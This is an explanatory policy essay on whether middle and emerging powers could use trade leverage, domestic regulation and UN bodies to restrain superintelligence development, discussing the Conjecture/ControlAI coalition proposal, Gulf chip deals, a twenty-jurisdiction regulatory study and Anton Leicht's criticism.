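States outside the United States and China could, in principle, refuse to trade with countries that allow dangerous AI development, and a detailed 2025 proposal explains how they might do it together. But emerging powers control few things that AI developers cannot get elsewhere, and the United States can hurt most of them more than they can hurt it. Their own laws also place almost no binding duties on the companies that build advanced models. A coalition that asked for something modest, such as access to safety test results, would therefore be more likely to succeed than one that tried to stop a superpower.

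### The 2025 coalition proposal

Two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, designed a treaty for "middle powers", states with some influence in world affairs that are not superpowers. The term covers rich countries such as Germany and Japan as well as most emerging powers, but not China. The treaty is meant to prevent anyone, including the superpowers, from developing superintelligence.

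The proposal assumes that middle powers lose however a race to superintelligence ends. If nobody can control the superintelligence, everyone may die. If one superpower controls it, that country may gain a permanent military and economic lead. A middle power that sides with the likely winner is betting that the winner will respect its independence afterwards, which the proposal calls the "Vassal's Wager".

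| Step | What would happen |
|---|---|
| Start | The treaty takes effect once its members have at least 20% of world output and 20% of world population |
| Trade limits | Members control exports of AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members |
| Penalties | As an outsider's research becomes more dangerous, members move from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and full economic isolation |
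| Self-defence | Members may treat the most dangerous research as an imminent threat comparable to an armed attack |
| Growth | Each new member makes staying out more costly, until one superpower joins and the other faces isolation |

The starting threshold protects early signatories from any burden until the group is large enough to have influence. Members would also agree on red lines and penalties in advance and impose the penalties together, so that no single country faced all the retaliation.

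The coalition would demand that outsiders accept a system for verifying that nobody is building superintelligence. One model for this system is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would limit the scale of AI training and require monitoring of advanced chips. MIRI's plan begins with an agreement between the United States and China, whereas the coalition would begin without them and try to force them to join.

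India and the members of the European Union could meet the threshold and start the treaty by themselves, since they have about 23% of the world's people and slightly more than 20% of its output. The ten emerging powers that Chivvis and Geaghan-Breiner selected would easily meet the population requirement, but at market exchange rates they produce only about an eighth of world output.

Size alone would not give the coalition much power. The ozone treaty's trade restrictions worked partly because its members soon produced and used most of the ozone-depleting chemicals. The AI coalition would start with almost none of the leading developers, so its first penalties would have to rely on other things those developers need.

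### What members could withhold

The most common source of leverage for these states is control over AI companies' access to their customers. India is among ChatGPT's largest markets. If it banned ChatGPT, OpenAI would lose many users, but many of them pay little or nothing, and Indian businesses would lose a tool that their foreign competitors kept. Governments might do better by acting as customers themselves. Brookings, a Washington research institute, recommends binding agreements on joint public procurement, which would give suppliers outside the United States and China a large and reliable market.

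It is also unclear whether market rules would change the models themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews arguments on both sides. A company might sell the same model everywhere and write extra safety documents only for the strictest market. But if a rule requires changes to the model, making a separate version for each country could cost more than meeting the strictest standard everywhere.

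Minerals have given China leverage. It refines most of the world's rare earths, and its export controls helped bring the United States to a trade truce in 2025. Among other emerging powers, Indonesia mines more than half of the world's nickel and South Africa most of its platinum, but cutting off either supply would hurt makers of steel, batteries and cars much more than AI developers.

Energy and capital are easier to replace. A Gulf state can offer cheap electricity and quick permits, but so can parts of the United States and Canada. Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX has invested in OpenAI, but it cannot withdraw money that OpenAI has already spent. Refusing to invest more would slow a developer only if other investors refused too.

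Rich American allies own the strongest assets, which are in the chip industry. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But guywj concedes in *The Future's Not Set* that ASML gave the Netherlands almost no leverage in negotiations over export controls, because the United States could retaliate through defence, finance and trade. The essay repeats a list of assets that allies could pool, which includes South Korean memory chips, Japanese chip-making equipment, and Canadian and Norwegian energy, but nothing from an emerging power.

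Emerging powers have the votes to pass almost any resolution in the UN General Assembly, but these resolutions, like the one on AI in nuclear command, do not bind the states that reject them.

American retaliation is the main threat to a coalition. Suppose joining would spare India $10 billion in expected harm from AI and $5 billion in coalition penalties, but cost it $12 billion in lost trade and technology, for a net gain of $3 billion. If Washington then threatened tariffs that would cost India $20 billion, joining would leave India $17 billion worse off, and the other members would have to pay it at least that much to keep it in. Washington could make separate threats or offers to each member until the coalition fell below its threshold.

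Tariffs do not always work, though, as Brazil's record exports in 2025 showed. Supporters of the coalition also suggest heavy penalties for members that leave. They think leaders would be hard to buy off if those leaders believed even a successful American superintelligence would end their country's independence. That may be true, but few leaders of emerging powers have said they believe this, and the BRICS have asked mainly for access to AI.

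Supporters accept that a superpower might put up with complete economic isolation to reach superintelligence first if it thought the technology was only a few years away. For that case, the proposal relies on a right of self-defence, which is its most dangerous part. The likely targets have nuclear weapons, and although the UN Charter recognises self-defence against an armed attack, few governments would agree that a training run counts as one.

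### The Gulf's chips and data centres

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have more to offer AI companies than most emerging powers do, and both have chosen to work closely with the United States.

| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Main local company | G42 | Humain, owned by the state investment fund |
| Data centres planned in 2025 | A 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, including 1 gigawatt for the Stargate project with OpenAI | About 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 |
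| Chips discussed in May 2025 | Up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year | Several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years |
| American authorisation in November 2025 | Up to 35,000 advanced chips for G42 | Up to 35,000 advanced chips for Humain |

The figure of 500,000 chips a year comes from a Reuters report on a preliminary agreement. About 100,000 of them would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the UAE. The UAE also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home, and to adopt security rules that would keep the chips from reaching China. G42 and Humain made similar security commitments to obtain their November licences.

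Washington keeps control because it has authorised only some of the chips discussed. It can approve the rest in stages and stop if a Gulf government breaks its promises or opposes American policy. Chips already installed would keep running but fall behind newer ones within a few years, and their owners would still depend on American companies for software and spare parts.

The Gulf states could cut off electricity to the data centres or seize them. American companies would lose expensive equipment, but they could keep training models elsewhere. The Stargate project's original plan for the United States was for 10 gigawatts of capacity, ten times that of its first site in Abu Dhabi. The UAE would lose its supply of chips and probably much of its wider relationship with Washington, which helps defend it against Iran.

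Forethought, a research group, mentions placing American data centres where others could easily attack them, to hold the United States to a deal. Data centres in the Gulf are exposed, but this gives leverage to anyone with missiles, including Iran, and a host country that attacked them would be damaging its own investment.

The US government showed in June 2026 how quickly it can cut off access to AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Fable and Mythos models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic responded the same day by disabling both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June,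 and Anthropic planned to restore Fable the next day, according to RANE (2026).

The order was a security measure, not a punishment for any foreign government, and it harmed the United States because American customers lost access too. A ban aimed at one country would be easier to maintain. No Gulf government could cut off American users in a comparable way.

Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes two options for middle powers without access to the strongest models: aligning with a superpower or coordinating with one another. Chatham House describes alignment as committing fully to one superpower's technology in return for guaranteed access and lower costs. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have moved a long way in this direction, so they are unlikely to found a coalition against American AI companies. The June order casts doubt on how reliable any guarantee of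 access would be.

### Twenty jurisdictions' own rules

Governments that want to limit foreign AI developers could start with their own laws. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules on general-purpose AI (models that can perform many different tasks) in the European Union and nineteen countries and territories. None is home to a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The researchers chose these jurisdictions for regional spread and partly for the languages they could read, so the sample is not representative. It includes Brazil, India, Nigeria, South Africa and the UAE, but not Indonesia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia or Türkiye.

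The team searched laws, guidance, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026 and found 101 relevant documents. They used an AI model to find and classify many of the passages, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. They sorted the passages into four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded when a full search found nothing in an area.

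Of the 382 provisions identified, 85 (22%) were binding and in force. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own.

| Jurisdiction | What the study found | Binding provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Rules in all four areas; a general AI bill still pending after more than three years | 18, in criminal, court and election rules |
| India | 20 provisions across all four areas | 1, for online platforms and other intermediaries |
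| United Arab Emirates | 32 provisions, none on reporting incidents | 2, both from a financial free zone in Dubai |
| Kenya | A strategy, a code of practice and a demanding bill | None |
| Nigeria | One bill, covering risk assessment and testing | None |
| South Africa | Nothing; the government withdrew a draft policy in April 2026 | None |

Brazil's binding rules govern how courts use AI and restrict faked election material, but they don't require developers to test their models. Only six of the 136 provisions on testing in the study's whole sample were binding. Two of those six applied to companies that build models, one in the EU and one in South Korea, although according to the study's summary, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes such a duty.

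The bans would also be of little use to negotiators drafting red lines. Ninety of the 127 dealt with how people use AI, and only 24 with what a system can do. One concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerned offensive hacking. The UAE had most of the bans on AI escaping human control, but they appear in non-binding ethics guidelines.

Even the two jurisdictions that set a numerical threshold chose different ones. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, while South Korea's threshold is 10²⁶. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under stricter rules in the EU but not in South Korea.

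The study probably understates what governments do in practice. It leaves out military rules and classifies documents by legal form, even where companies treat official guidance as an order, which an expert told the researchers happens in Japan. Countries without frontier developers also have less reason to regulate how companies build models. But the results make it seem less likely that these governments will soon demand strict limits from the United States. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted some of the most demanding bills, but none of those bills has passed.

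### Leicht's criticism and the replies

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht argues that middle powers should stop trying to influence how American and Chinese companies develop AI. He points to the EU's AI Act, which officials have repeatedly delayed enforcing. He expects AI companies to ask Washington to intervene if a rule becomes burdensome. He thinks foreign regulation worked better when it was a technical subject that few politicians noticed.

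Leicht praises the Conjecture and ControlAI paper for being honest about what stopping superintelligence would take, but thinks it also shows why the plan would fail. He calls it "an all-in strategy with no off-ramps" that would richly reward any member for defecting. He also argues that such campaigns do harm, because they ask governments to use scarce influence on a global cause instead of their own interests, and because they let American opponents of regulation present safety rules as a foreign imposition.

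He would rather middle powers prepare for AI they cannot control, by improving their defences against its misuse and protecting their economies. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, add that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in putting frontier AI to good use in government and business. Most of the countries Schwab and colleagues studied already follow something like this advice, since their rules mainly concern how people use AI.

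The claim about national interest is the weakest part of Leicht's case. If superintelligence could kill a country's people or end its independence, preventing it is in that country's interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to challenge the assumption that a pause would be against a state's self-interest. But a government that wants a pause may still have no way to get one.

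In a later essay, Leicht estimates that a group of allies would need $500 billion to build their own frontier AI company. The best reply on leverage comes from guywj, who argues that each ally's leverage has failed when used alone, but that the allies have never seriously tried to pool it. Pooling it would cost far less than $500 billion, and if it failed, the same alliance could still build the company. American pressure could split the group under either plan, so guywj would try the cheaper one first.

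However, guywj wants the allies to bargain for access to frontier AI, not for limits on it. The two aims can conflict, because a country with early access to the best models benefits when those models improve. The aims are more compatible if the demands are modest. A coalition could offer chips, sites and government contracts in return for reliable access, independent testing before release and prompt reports of accidents. American companies could accept those terms without stopping their research, and a member could leave the coalition without risking a confrontation with a superpower.

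Leicht's objections apply much less to this kind of bargain. India or Brazil could begin by requiring test results from any company that sells AI to its government. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions already have a body that can evaluate AI, but only the EU's has the power to act on what it finds.

### The UN's scientific panel and global dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies open to countries with no frontier AI companies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality, and one of the panel's two chairs must come from a developing country. The panel summarises research on AI's risks, opportunities and effects in a yearly report, but may not prescribe policy in it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting for governments, companies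 and researchers, with sessions planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

Neither body can inspect a company, set a limit or punish anyone, and both deal only with civilian AI. The panel could still help governments decide whether to join an agreement. They need to know how likely a catastrophe is and how much a limit would reduce the danger, and governments of countries without frontier companies have little evidence of their own. These governments might trust a panel with Indian, Brazilian and African members more than a warning from an American company that would benefit from strict rules.

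The panel's influence depends on what information its members can get. Private companies hold most of the information about the strongest models, and the panel cannot compel them to share it. If the United States repeated its June order, foreign experts could not even use the models they were assessing.

Emerging powers have used the UN's work on AI mainly to ask for training, technology and a larger voice. They also helped establish the UN's AI panel despite American opposition. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States against. But support for the UN's role depends on who makes a proposal and what it contains, as the divided committee vote on Russia's draft showed in November.

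Taking part may matter even in bodies without power, because the countries present can influence definitions and priorities before anyone negotiates a binding rule. According to Schwab and colleagues, no African, South Asian or Southeast Asian country helped negotiate the Council of Europe's 2024 convention, the only binding international treaty on AI. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) argues that Western governments and companies often write AI rules without considering poorer countries' circumstances. If poorer countries had helped set the agenda, they might have asked for more work on models that perform badly in African languages, or on who pays when a foreign system causes harm.

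Companies and campaigners also attend many of these meetings, but *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds that states still set the agenda, negotiate the texts and carry them out. It also finds that only a few states take part continuously in the most important initiatives. South Africa or Indonesia could therefore gain influence fairly cheaply by sending the same well-prepared specialists every year, though neither could use a UN seat to make an American company stop training a model.
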